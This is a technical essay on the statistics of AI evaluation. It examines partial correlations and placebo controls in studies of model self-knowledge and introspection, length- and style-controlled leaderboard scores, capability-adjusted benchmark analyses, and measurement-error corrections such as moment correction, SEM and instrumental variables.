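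The placebo comparison therefore addresses most of the concern about an imperfect control, but the result is still too uncertain to show self-knowledge. The models' own forecasts scored 0.13 higher than the placebo, with an interval from −0.002 to +0.263. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of task types, of which there were only 11. For any one model, a partial correlation over 11 types would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant.

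The result also depends on the example questions. With four other sets of examples, the average partial correlation was only 0.02 to 0.05, and with all the task types in one prompt it was −0.06. This suggests that the forecasts are noisy, which would make any real self-knowledge look smaller. But Kim and Moon also use a simpler test to conclude that the models know little in advance. The forecasts identified the harder of two task types in only 52% of cases, weighted by the gap in accuracy, compared with 94% for the other models' average.

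The results were different once the models answered questions. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each type, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers. This answer probability had a partial correlation of +0.26 with accuracy (interval +0.18 to +0.34), and the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 models. The placebo, which used other models' answer probabilities, again gave −0.01.

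The signal and the outcome came from some of the same questions, so they might share error. Kim and Moon checked for this by leaving the five questions out of the accuracy figures, which changed the result by less than 0.01. When they had all the questions available, they also took answer probability from one random half and accuracy from the other. The partial correlation was +0.35, compared with +0.38 when both came from the same half. Controlling for answer length didn't weaken the result either. This is good evidence that answer probability contains information particular to each model.

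The difference between +0.26 and +0.12 is less certain than it may look. Answer probability did better than the forecast for 17 of the 26 models. If neither signal were better and the models were independent, we would see 17 or more about 8% of the time. Answer probability may carry information that the control lacks, but so far that information is too weak to be very useful. Kim and Moon used answer probability to rank types of task for handing over to a stronger model. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, it scored 0.11 with five questions per type, while the control, the other models' average accuracy, scored 0.84.

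Finally, Kim and Moon fine-tuned three models to forecast their own accuracy and tested them on types of task they had not seen in training. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the partial correlation rose from about 0 to +0.36. But training it instead on the accuracy of *another* model raised the correlation to +0.40, even though that other model tended to be strong where GLM-4.6V-Flash was weak. Without this second placebo, the evaluators could easily have reported that training had taught the model its own weaknesses.

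### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

Researchers use a similar argument to test for introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model given the same information, it may have access to something the other model lacks. *Looking Inward* (2024) made this claim for models fine-tuned to predict their own answers. For example, a model had to predict the second character of the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt. It did this better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts about its behaviour.

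Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model is also more similar to itself than to any other model. Two models with different training data may generalize differently from the same facts, so the second could predict the first less accurately than the first predicts itself, even if neither can introspect. *Looking Inward* controlled for the facts learned in fine-tuning but not for this similarity. This probably biased its results in favour of introspection, though the objection alone doesn't show that similarity explains a model's whole advantage in predicting itself.

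One of the paper's negative results is slight evidence against that explanation. *Looking Inward* found no advantage when models predicted their own sycophancy, meaning whether a user's hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers. A model also resembles itself in its sycophancy, so similarity should have helped there too, if the predictions were at all accurate.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. They showed each model pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct preference was the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The reported preference came from asking the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. They correlated every model's reported preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own, and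 tested whether a model's reports matched its own direct preferences more closely than the similarity between models would predict.

The study measured similarity between models in two ways. The first sorted pairs of models into categories, ranging from copies of the same model trained from different random starting points to unrelated models. A model's reports matched its own direct preferences no better than those of its close relatives, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. The second measure was the correlation between two models' direct preferences. With this correlation controlled for, a model's reports matched its own preferences slightly less well than expected. A further experiment on predicting the next word gave similar results.

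A noisy measure of similarity would leave in place part of the advantage that comes from similarity, so a model could appear to introspect when it does not. A claim of introspection that relied on such a control would be weak. The same bias makes Song and colleagues' null result more convincing, because they found no advantage even though coarse categories probably control for similarity incompletely.

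The second measure has a different problem, because controlling for it can remove real introspection. Suppose a model's reports depend only on its own direct preferences, plus noise, and correlate with them at 0.20. If another model's preferences correlate with the first model's at $s$, the reports will correlate with that other model's preferences at

$$0.20 \times s.$$

The correlation is 0.18 for $s = 0.9$ and 0.10 for $s = 0.5$. When a model is paired with itself, $s = 1$ and the correlation is 0.20. These points lie on a straight line, so a regression that controls for $s$ finds no extra effect of using the same model, even though the reports in this example come entirely from the model's own preferences. Controlling for $s$ is over-adjustment here because $s$ contains the effect that the researchers are looking for.

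Comparing near-identical models reduces confounding, but it also reduces the advantage that introspection could produce. If two copies' preferences correlate at 0.95, introspection would give a model an advantage of only 0.01 at predicting itself, which would be very hard to detect.

Song and colleagues' result is still some evidence against introspection. Their second regression gave a negative same-model effect, while the example above predicts zero. We would expect a negative effect if reports reflect knowledge that many models share, because each model's quirks make its direct preferences correlate perfectly with themselves but don't help its reports. The correlations between reported and direct preferences were also low, never above 0.25 even within one model. This makes strong introspection about grammar unlikely in these models. The result doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, which fine-tuned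 its models and tested other behaviour. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger or closed models might give a different result.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues tested introspection without measuring similarity. They asked four models whether they had written a sentence at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Other models judged the same sentences from only the text and the prompt. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than guessing. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Because all the accuracies were so low, the result is good evidence that the models could not do this task, but weak evidence about introspection on tasks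 where they do better.

More recent studies disagree, partly because they use different tests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one task, the labels described how strongly a model relied on its stored knowledge rather than on contradictory information in the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) had argued that success at this task shows introspection about conflicting beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later computation. The classifiers chose the correct category out of three for 50% to 57% of examples, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

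These classifiers are a weak control because they use only a small part of the information in the prompt. This should make introspection easier to find, so the models' failure to beat them counts against it. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models used the same information, because they might have succeeded on different examples. Singh and colleagues addressed this more directly for Ji-An and colleagues' (2025) older version of the experiment. Singh's team shuffled the original labels before deriving new ones from the hidden states, which removed the connection with the meaning of the input. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

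The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change a model's hidden states directly. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Jack Lindsey (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, a 2026 paper by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), reports related work. In these experiments, researchers decide when to intervene, so similarity between models cannot explain a correct report.

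A model that correctly reports an intervention might be detecting only that its internal state is unusual, which is another effect of inserting a concept. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an intervention here too, even after instructions that explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied. They accept that inserting a concept gives the model access to information that the input lacks. They dispute only whether a correct report requires the model to represent its own state as altered by researchers.

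## What happens when benchmark scores are adjusted for length or general capability?

Leaderboards for AI models also control for one quantity to isolate another, and some use the adjusted figure as a model's main score. Their controls, such as answer length or a model's release date, often contain no random error. The main risk is that the control reflects something other than what the evaluator wants to remove.

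### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model could raise its win rate just by writing more, and proposed a correction. They fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ are

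$$(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the answers and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens large differences, so going from long to extremely long matters little. The third term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

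To apply the correction, the evaluator first fits a regression across all models to estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$, then fits a separate regression for each model to estimate its other coefficients. Finally, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. For example, suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, has $\phi_m = 1$ and always writes answers one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the third term, its log-odds are $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, which gives a win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

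Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model and type of win rate (%) | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
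| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction nearly eliminated the differences for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it only narrowed the range from 15.2 percentage points to 12.1. The remaining gap could mean that the correction is incomplete or that Claude's concise answers left out something useful, and evaluators can't tell which from the length of the answers.

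Adjusting win rates also raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Human voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than people do. It doesn't show that the adjusted score measures only quality.

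Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the judge's preference. Their regression therefore estimates which model the judge would prefer if both wrote equally long answers. This is a different question from which model gives better answers, because useful detail adds length.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted win rate was 25.9%. Because all the bad answers were short, the regression attributed their losses to length and removed the penalty. Dubois and colleagues responded by shrinking the length coefficient slightly towards zero, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced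 the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

The same thing can happen by accident if a model writes short answers mainly when it has little to say. Another problem arises if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has to extrapolate to equal lengths, where there is little data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and says it may have distorted the adjusted win rate of one of the paper's own models, whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters during training. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to provide the missing comparisons.

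### Style control on Arena

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) applied a similar correction to human votes. It starts from the site's usual ranking method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and sets the log-odds that a voter prefers the left-hand answer to $\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}}$. Style control adds four terms, for the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. It divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as 0.02, while 20 against 40 counts as 0.33. The ranking then uses only the $\beta$ values.

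Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

Answer length, like prompt length, can be measured without error, but it combines padding, which the evaluator wants to discount, with useful detail. Suppose the two vary equally and independently from answer to answer, and voters give 1 point for each unit of detail and 0.5 for each unit of padding. The regression has a single length coefficient for all models, which would be 0.75. A model that writes one extra unit of detail would then gain 1 point and lose 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25, while a model that writes one extra unit of padding would end up at −0.25. Correcting for padding alone would give them 1 and 0. The detailed model still ranks higher in this example, but it loses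 three quarters of the credit it deserves.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. On a reasoning question, for example, working through the steps may make an answer both longer and better. They therefore describe the analysis as observational and propose randomized trials. The reward-model audit described earlier found another weakness of length as a control, which is that length couldn't distinguish a docstring from an ordinary comment of the same size.

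The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. Arena chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because such features are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. But the right correction can differ between tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the standard Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

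In May 2026, Arena added two more features for battles that it inserts into a user's conversation with a single model. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Correcting for side is much safer than controlling for length. The side on which an answer appears is known exactly and doesn't affect the answer's quality, so removing its influence can't remove quality as well.

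### Subtracting general capability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. Evaluators who want to show that a benchmark measures something more specific than general capability therefore need to rule out general capability as the explanation for its scores. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability.

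General capability has to be estimated from the benchmarks themselves. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, with an expected score of

$$\text{logistic}\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big).$$

A single fit to all the available scores estimates these values together. Each model needs at least four scores, but not a score on every benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An evaluator could then subtract the expected score from the actual one and study the remainder.

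Any error in the capability estimate leaves some capability in that remainder. We can work out how much in a simple case. Suppose all benchmarks measure only general capability, with independent errors, and every pair correlates at $r$. The evaluator averages $p$ of them into a capability score, then controls for it when correlating two *other* benchmarks. Substituting the reliability of the average into the earlier formula gives a false partial correlation of

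$$\frac{r}{1 + pr}.$$

With $r = 0.73$, the false correlation is 0.42 if the capability score comes from one benchmark, 0.19 if it comes from four and 0.02 if it comes from 39. Two safety benchmarks that measure only capability could therefore appear to share a "safety factor" when the capability score is based on a few tests. Averaging many benchmarks largely prevents this, because with $p$ benchmarks the false correlation is always below $1/p$.

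This defence works only against independent errors. An index built mostly from mathematics and coding tests may miss abilities that a safety benchmark requires, such as following long instructions, and adding more mathematics tests won't help. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimize their models for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models' capability. Those models' remainders on other benchmarks would then be too low.

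Including the benchmark under study in the capability score causes the opposite error. In the simple case above, if we residualize 12 benchmarks on the average of the same 12, the subtraction alone makes every pair of residuals correlate at $-1/11$, or about −0.09.

### The "Claudiness" dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the name "Claudiness" for what remains in benchmark scores after accounting for general capability. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to all the benchmarks listed for it, so it seems to reflect general capability.

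The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The analyst first described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague then pointed out that it distinguished Claude models from others. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

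The negative weights are less informative than they look. The method makes the second component orthogonal to the first, so the products of their weights on each benchmark must sum to zero. If the first component's weights are all positive, the second must therefore have both positive and negative weights, whatever the data. A model with a high score on the second component does better on agentic tests than on vision and mathematics, relative to the general pattern, but it could still be good at mathematics.

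The second component may still reflect capability even though it is uncorrelated with the first, because the first is only an estimate of capability. A different selection of benchmarks would change both components.

The evidence for the second component is also fairly weak. Its size was borderline compared with the components of random data, and the analyst named it after seeing which models scored highest. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could exaggerate any resemblance between models from the same developer. But random noise would be unlikely to put five models from one company at the top and five from another at the bottom, and the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. The analyst treats the component as slight evidence that developers improve different abilities through separate work.

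### Release date as a control

Newer models are usually more capable, so some of the correlation between benchmarks reflects progress over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, removed this trend to test whether benchmarks of economically valuable work measure something distinct. An earlier study, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, had used a scaling law to predict each model's scores from its size, then subtracted those predictions from the actual scores. Developers rarely publish the size of the newest models, so Zhu used release date instead.

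The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot and included 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but models only the variance that benchmarks share. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance. Zhu then regressed every benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

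This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. The drop was 24.1 points with only one configuration per base model. So it is unclear how much the adjustment changed the structure of the scores.

The first factor's share is also a poor measure of how much capability an adjustment removes. For 58 models with known training compute, controlling for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but controlling for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Adding a control can't increase the variance left in any benchmark, but the share can still rise because it is measured relative to the shared variance that remains.

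Release date is known exactly, but it is a weak control for general capability. A linear fit on date explained 48% of the variance in the first factor. If we treat that factor as capability, date has the same effect as a noisy control with a reliability of 0.48. The benchmarks in Zhu's data correlate at 0.79 on average. Two benchmarks that measured only capability and correlated at 0.79 would still correlate at 0.66 after we adjusted for date. Models released on the same day get the same adjustment, even if one is a developer's largest model and the other is a small one, or if one comes from a leading company and the other from a company a year behind. An S-shaped curve fit slightly better than the straight line, but Zhu didn't try using it to adjust the benchmark scores.

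The adjustment can also remove too much, because the trend that Zhu subtracted includes real improvement from better training data and methods. Zhu acknowledges this and asks only what the benchmarks measure beyond what a model's release date predicts. For buyers, Zhu suggests comparing models released around the same time, which avoids having to estimate the trend.

After the adjustment, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. A predictive test gave some evidence against this result, but it depended on the method used. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. The three factors explained 81% of the variance in held-out models, compared with 77% for the average. This improvement was statistically significant with the best-fitting method, but the average predicted better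 with tree-based methods.

Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain structure that a single index misses. This may be right, but a single construct could produce a similar gain. If some benchmarks measure capability more reliably than others, a three-factor method can give them more weight, which a plain average can't. The eight other benchmarks gained slightly more than the economic ones, so the result isn't evidence that economic benchmarks are special, and Zhu doesn't claim it is.

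### Failures that models share

Developers sometimes use one model to check another, which works poorly if both make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs of models will fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shorten one model's answer by reusing patterns from another's. The less the program could reuse, the greater the distance between the two models. They then shuffled the bytes within each answer, measured the distance again and subtracted the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicted. They interpret the remainder as a difference between the processes that generate the models' text.

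Tieman and Markou tested whether the residual distance between two models correlated with how often they gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, corrected for chance. They controlled for the two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies. The partial correlation was −0.148, so pairs with a larger residual distance tended to share fewer failures. When Tieman and Markou also controlled for the difference in meaning between the models' answers, the correlation became −0.216, with an interval from −0.309 to −0.122. They conclude that capability and similarity of meaning do not account for the association.

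The partial correlation depends heavily on how the analysis controls for capability. Tieman and Markou report −0.026 with a linear control based on raw accuracies, −0.110 with a quadratic control, and −0.143 with all values replaced by ranks, which they argue fit the data best. They also report that the choice of control variables changed the result, from −0.037 with the accuracy gap alone to −0.148 with the gap and average accuracy together.

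The association strengthens with better controls, but this would be more reassuring if an incomplete control were the only problem. The control's errors are also not independent of the outcome, because the accuracies and the shared failures come from the same answers. A lucky guess, for example, raises a model's measured accuracy and also removes a possible shared failure. The resulting bias could go in either direction, depending on how distance relates to capability. It is probably small, because most benchmarks have hundreds of questions and each model answered them five times.

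A larger problem would remain even with unlimited questions. Accuracy affects how often two models can fail together, and the correction for chance removes only part of this effect. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each miss 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and their errors are related only through difficulty. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer half the time. Tieman and Markou's measure should ideally be zero here, but it is 0.12, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate and ignores that both models make more errors on the same questions. Two stronger models that miss none of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones would score 0.07. The study's averages range from about 0.09 to 0.17, so difficulty alone could account for much of the measured value.

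Shared failure therefore varies with accuracy even when the models have nothing else in common, and the relationship may not be linear. If distance also varies with accuracy, the way evaluators control for accuracy determines how much of this effect remains in the result. Calculating accuracy from one half of the questions and shared failures from the other would remove the influence of lucky guesses, but shared failure would still depend on accuracy.

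The increase from −0.148 to −0.216 adds less evidence than it seems to. With capability controlled, difference in meaning had almost no relation to shared failure (−0.019), but it correlated at 0.79 with the residual distance. Putting these three numbers into the formula for a partial correlation gives

$$\frac{-0.148 - (-0.019)(0.79)}{\sqrt{(1-0.019^2)(1-0.79^2)}} \approx -0.22.$$

This is suppression, as in the example where prompt length improved a probe. The same calculation for difference in meaning, controlling for distance, gives +0.16, as Tieman and Markou found. They rightly warn that this doesn't make diversity of meaning harmful.

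Subtraction also determined the sign of the main result. Before the shuffled distance was removed, models that were further apart shared slightly *more* failures (+0.101), and the shuffled distance had an even stronger positive correlation with shared failures (+0.150). Tieman and Markou interpret the reversal as evidence that the residual is closer to the underlying process. But the sign would reverse for any two variables with these correlations to shared failures, as long as they correlate with each other above about $0.101/0.150 = 0.67$. The residual may still be useful for choosing pairs of models, since the association was negative on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou's interpretation would need evidence about the models' processes that doesn't come from the subtraction.

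## Can measurement-error models repair the analysis?

Ordinary regression treats a recorded control signal as if it were the construct it is meant to measure. A measurement-error model, also called an errors-in-variables model, represents the noise in the signal and estimates what the coefficients would be without it. This requires information that the regression doesn't contain, such as the signals' reliabilities, a second measurement of each signal, or a sample with recorded true values.

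### Taking the noise out of the variances

In the earlier example, a probe measures how familiar a topic is to the model, and token confidence measures how easy the question is. Suppose the probe score $X$ has a reliability of 0.8 and token confidence $Z$ has a reliability of 0.6. Familiarity and easiness correlate at 0.8. Success $Y$ correlates at 0.7 with easiness, and familiarity has no influence of its own on success. If the measurement errors are independent, the evaluator will observe correlations of 0.501 between $X$ and $Y$, 0.542 between $Z$ and $Y$, and 0.554 between $X$ and $Z$. The partial correlation between the probe score and success, controlling for token confidence, is then 0.29, although it should be zero.

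With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, least squares finds the coefficients that solve two equations:

$$1\,b_X + 0.554\,b_Z = 0.501, \qquad 0.554\,b_X + 1\,b_Z = 0.542.$$

The solution is $b_X = 0.29$ and $b_Z = 0.38$. The two 1s are the variances of the signals. Independent noise increases a signal's variance but doesn't change its covariance with anything else, so the 1s are the only numbers in the equations that the noise has distorted. The simplest correction replaces each 1 with the true-score part of the variance, which is the reliability:

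$$0.8\,b_X + 0.554\,b_Z = 0.501, \qquad 0.554\,b_X + 0.6\,b_Z = 0.542.$$

Now $b_X = 0$ and $b_Z = 0.90$. Statisticians call this a moment correction, because variances and covariances are second moments. The same reasoning gives a corrected partial correlation, where $a$ and $c$ are the reliabilities of $X$ and $Z$:

$$\frac{c\,r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(c - r_{YZ}^2)(ac - r_{XZ}^2)}}.$$

Setting $a = c = 1$ turns this back into the ordinary partial correlation.

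### The answer depends on the assumed reliability

The correction gave the right answer because we used the right reliabilities. The next table shows what happens when the evaluator assumes different reliabilities for token confidence, while the observed correlations and the probe's reliability of 0.8 stay the same.

| Assumed reliability of $Z$ | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.83 |
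| 0.5 | −0.36 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.34 |

An evaluator who assumed a reliability of 0.75 would report a real contribution from familiarity, while one who assumed 0.5 would report that familiarity reduces success. Below about 0.44, the formula gives values beyond −1, so no set of true scores with that reliability could have produced the data. Even an error of 0.05 in either direction moves the result to −0.14 or 0.09, and errors of that size are common when the evaluator estimates reliability from 200 questions and two runs.

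Evaluators should therefore report their conclusion over a range of plausible reliabilities instead of a single corrected number. The formula makes this easy, because the sign of the result depends only on its numerator. The numerator is zero when

$$c = \frac{r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{r_{XY}},$$

which is 0.60 here. The evaluator can calculate this break-even value from the observed correlations alone and then argue about whether the control is better than that. The probe's own reliability affects only the size of the result. If token confidence has an assumed reliability of 0.75, changing the probe's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 moves the corrected partial correlation only from 0.24 to 0.18.

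Rerunning the model usually gives too high an estimate of $c$, because it doesn't reveal errors in token confidence that persist across runs. The plausible range for $c$ should therefore extend well below that estimate. In this example, if reruns gave 0.75 and the evaluator used only that value, the corrected analysis would still show a contribution of 0.21 that doesn't exist.

Shared error can make the corrected result worse than the uncorrected one. Suppose the errors of the probe and token confidence correlate at 0.3 because both signals come from the same run. The correlation between the signals then rises to 0.64. The true partial correlation is still zero, but the ordinary estimate is now 0.24, and the moment correction gives −0.31 even with exactly the right reliabilities. To fix this, the evaluator would also have to estimate the covariance of the errors from repeated runs and subtract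 it from the covariance of the signals.

### When both signals measure the same thing

The correction fails in the case that worries evaluators most, where the probe and token confidence both measure only easiness. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the signals correlate at $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} = 0.693$. Dividing by the same square root gives a corrected correlation of exactly 1. The two noise-free predictors are then perfectly correlated, so no amount of data can separate their effects.

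Small errors in the estimated reliabilities determine the result. If the evaluator slightly overestimates the reliability of token confidence but gets the probe's right, the corrected regression gives all the credit to the probe. Overestimating only the probe's reliability does the reverse. If the evaluator instead underestimates either reliability, the estimated correlation between the constructs exceeds 1, and the software will report an error or an impossible solution.

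If a regression corrected for measurement error has enormous standard errors or fails to converge, the signals may measure the same construct. It makes more sense to check first whether the corrected correlation between the signals is convincingly below 1. If it isn't, the evaluator has no basis for asking which construct matters.

### Several indicators per construct

Structural equation modelling (SEM) estimates the reliabilities and the regression together. The evaluator needs several indicators of each construct, such as token confidence under three wordings of the question. The model assumes that indicators of the same construct correlate only because of that construct.

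Suppose token confidence under wordings 1 and 2 correlates at 0.60, under 1 and 3 at 0.48, and under 2 and 3 at 0.40. If these three indicators share only the construct, each correlation is the product of two loadings, where a loading is an indicator's correlation with the construct. Three correlations are enough to find the three loadings. The squared loading is $0.60 \times 0.48 / 0.40 = 0.72$ for the first indicator, 0.50 for the second and 0.32 for the third. The evaluator can use these squared loadings as the reliabilities instead of guessing them or assuming they are equal. SEM software estimates the loadings for all the constructs together with the regression coefficients, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed covariances.

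Westfall and Yarkoni tested the approach on 604 adults who had completed two rival personality inventories, the NEO-PI-R, which measures the "Big Five" traits, and the HEXACO-PI, which measures six. They had also reported how often they did 400 things, such as playing chess or yelling at a stranger, which earlier researchers had grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Personality theory predicts that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness should be the same construct in both inventories. Neuroticism in the NEO should be similar but not identical to emotionality in the HEXACO, and the two versions of agreeableness should also differ. The sixth HEXACO trait, honesty-humility, should have no equivalent in the NEO.

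In ordinary regressions, the NEO and HEXACO versions of all five paired traits appeared to contribute independently to many behaviours, even where the two versions were in theory the same trait. In the SEM analyses, the two versions of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness almost never did. Neuroticism and emotionality still contributed separately to many behaviours. For agreeableness, the NEO version often added to the HEXACO version, but rarely the other way round. With either method, honesty-humility helped predict some behaviours after controlling for the NEO traits.

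This is good evidence that the ordinary regressions had exaggerated the differences between the inventories. The missing contributions are weaker evidence that the three traits are identical, because an SEM has little power to detect a small difference between nearly collinear constructs. But some contributions remained after the correction, mostly where theory had predicted them.

Westfall and Yarkoni also showed what to do with only one indicator per construct. The evaluator chooses a reliability $\alpha$ and fixes the indicator's error variance at $1-\alpha$ times its observed variance. NEO neuroticism scores had a variance of 0.42, for example, so an assumed reliability of 0.4 implies an error variance of 0.25. The evaluator then refits the model over a range of reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for self-reported illegal drug use:

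| Claim about predicting drug use | Reliability needed | Reliability estimated from the items |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and emotionality each contribute | 0.5 or more | Not given, but 0.5 is a low bar for such scales |
| Both versions of agreeableness contribute | 0.92 or more | 0.73 and 0.79 |
| Honesty-humility adds to the NEO traits | 0.78 or more | 0.66 to 0.79, averaging 0.74 |
| Both versions of extraversion, openness or conscientiousness contribute | No value is enough | – |

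The first claim holds up, the second very probably fails, and the evidence for the third is weak at best. As in the token-confidence example, the models stopped giving possible solutions once the assumed reliability was too low. Evaluators could make a table like this from published data alone.

### The cost in sample size

A corrected analysis rightly gives less certain estimates than an ordinary regression. When the control is noisy, it is less clear how much to adjust, so the standard error of the corrected coefficient grows. In an ordinary regression, by contrast, more noise in the control typically makes it easier to get a significant result.

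Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations an SEM needs to detect a real contribution 80% of the time. They simulated strong confounding, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two constructs and a partial correlation of 0.7 between the control construct and the outcome. The focal signal had no noise.

| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Control with reliability 0.8 | Control with reliability 0.4 |
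|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Probably tens of thousands |

Noise in the focal signal would raise these numbers further. When confounding was weak, with both 0.7s reduced to 0.3, noise in the control had much less effect. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 then took about 200 observations with either a perfect control or one of reliability 0.8, and about 300 with one of reliability 0.4. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% except with the noisiest control, where it rose, but not much beyond 10%.

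Even the easiest case in the table needs 80 independent observations, so an evaluator comparing a dozen models has too few to use the correction. An evaluator with thousands of benchmark questions usually has enough.

### A second measurement as an instrument

If the evaluator has measured token confidence in two separate runs, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, an instrumental-variables regression can correct for the noise without a separate estimate of the reliability. The simplest version assumes that the probe score has no error and takes two steps:

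1. Regress $Z_1$ on $Z_2$ and the probe score, and save the predicted values.
2. Regress success on the probe score and those predicted values.

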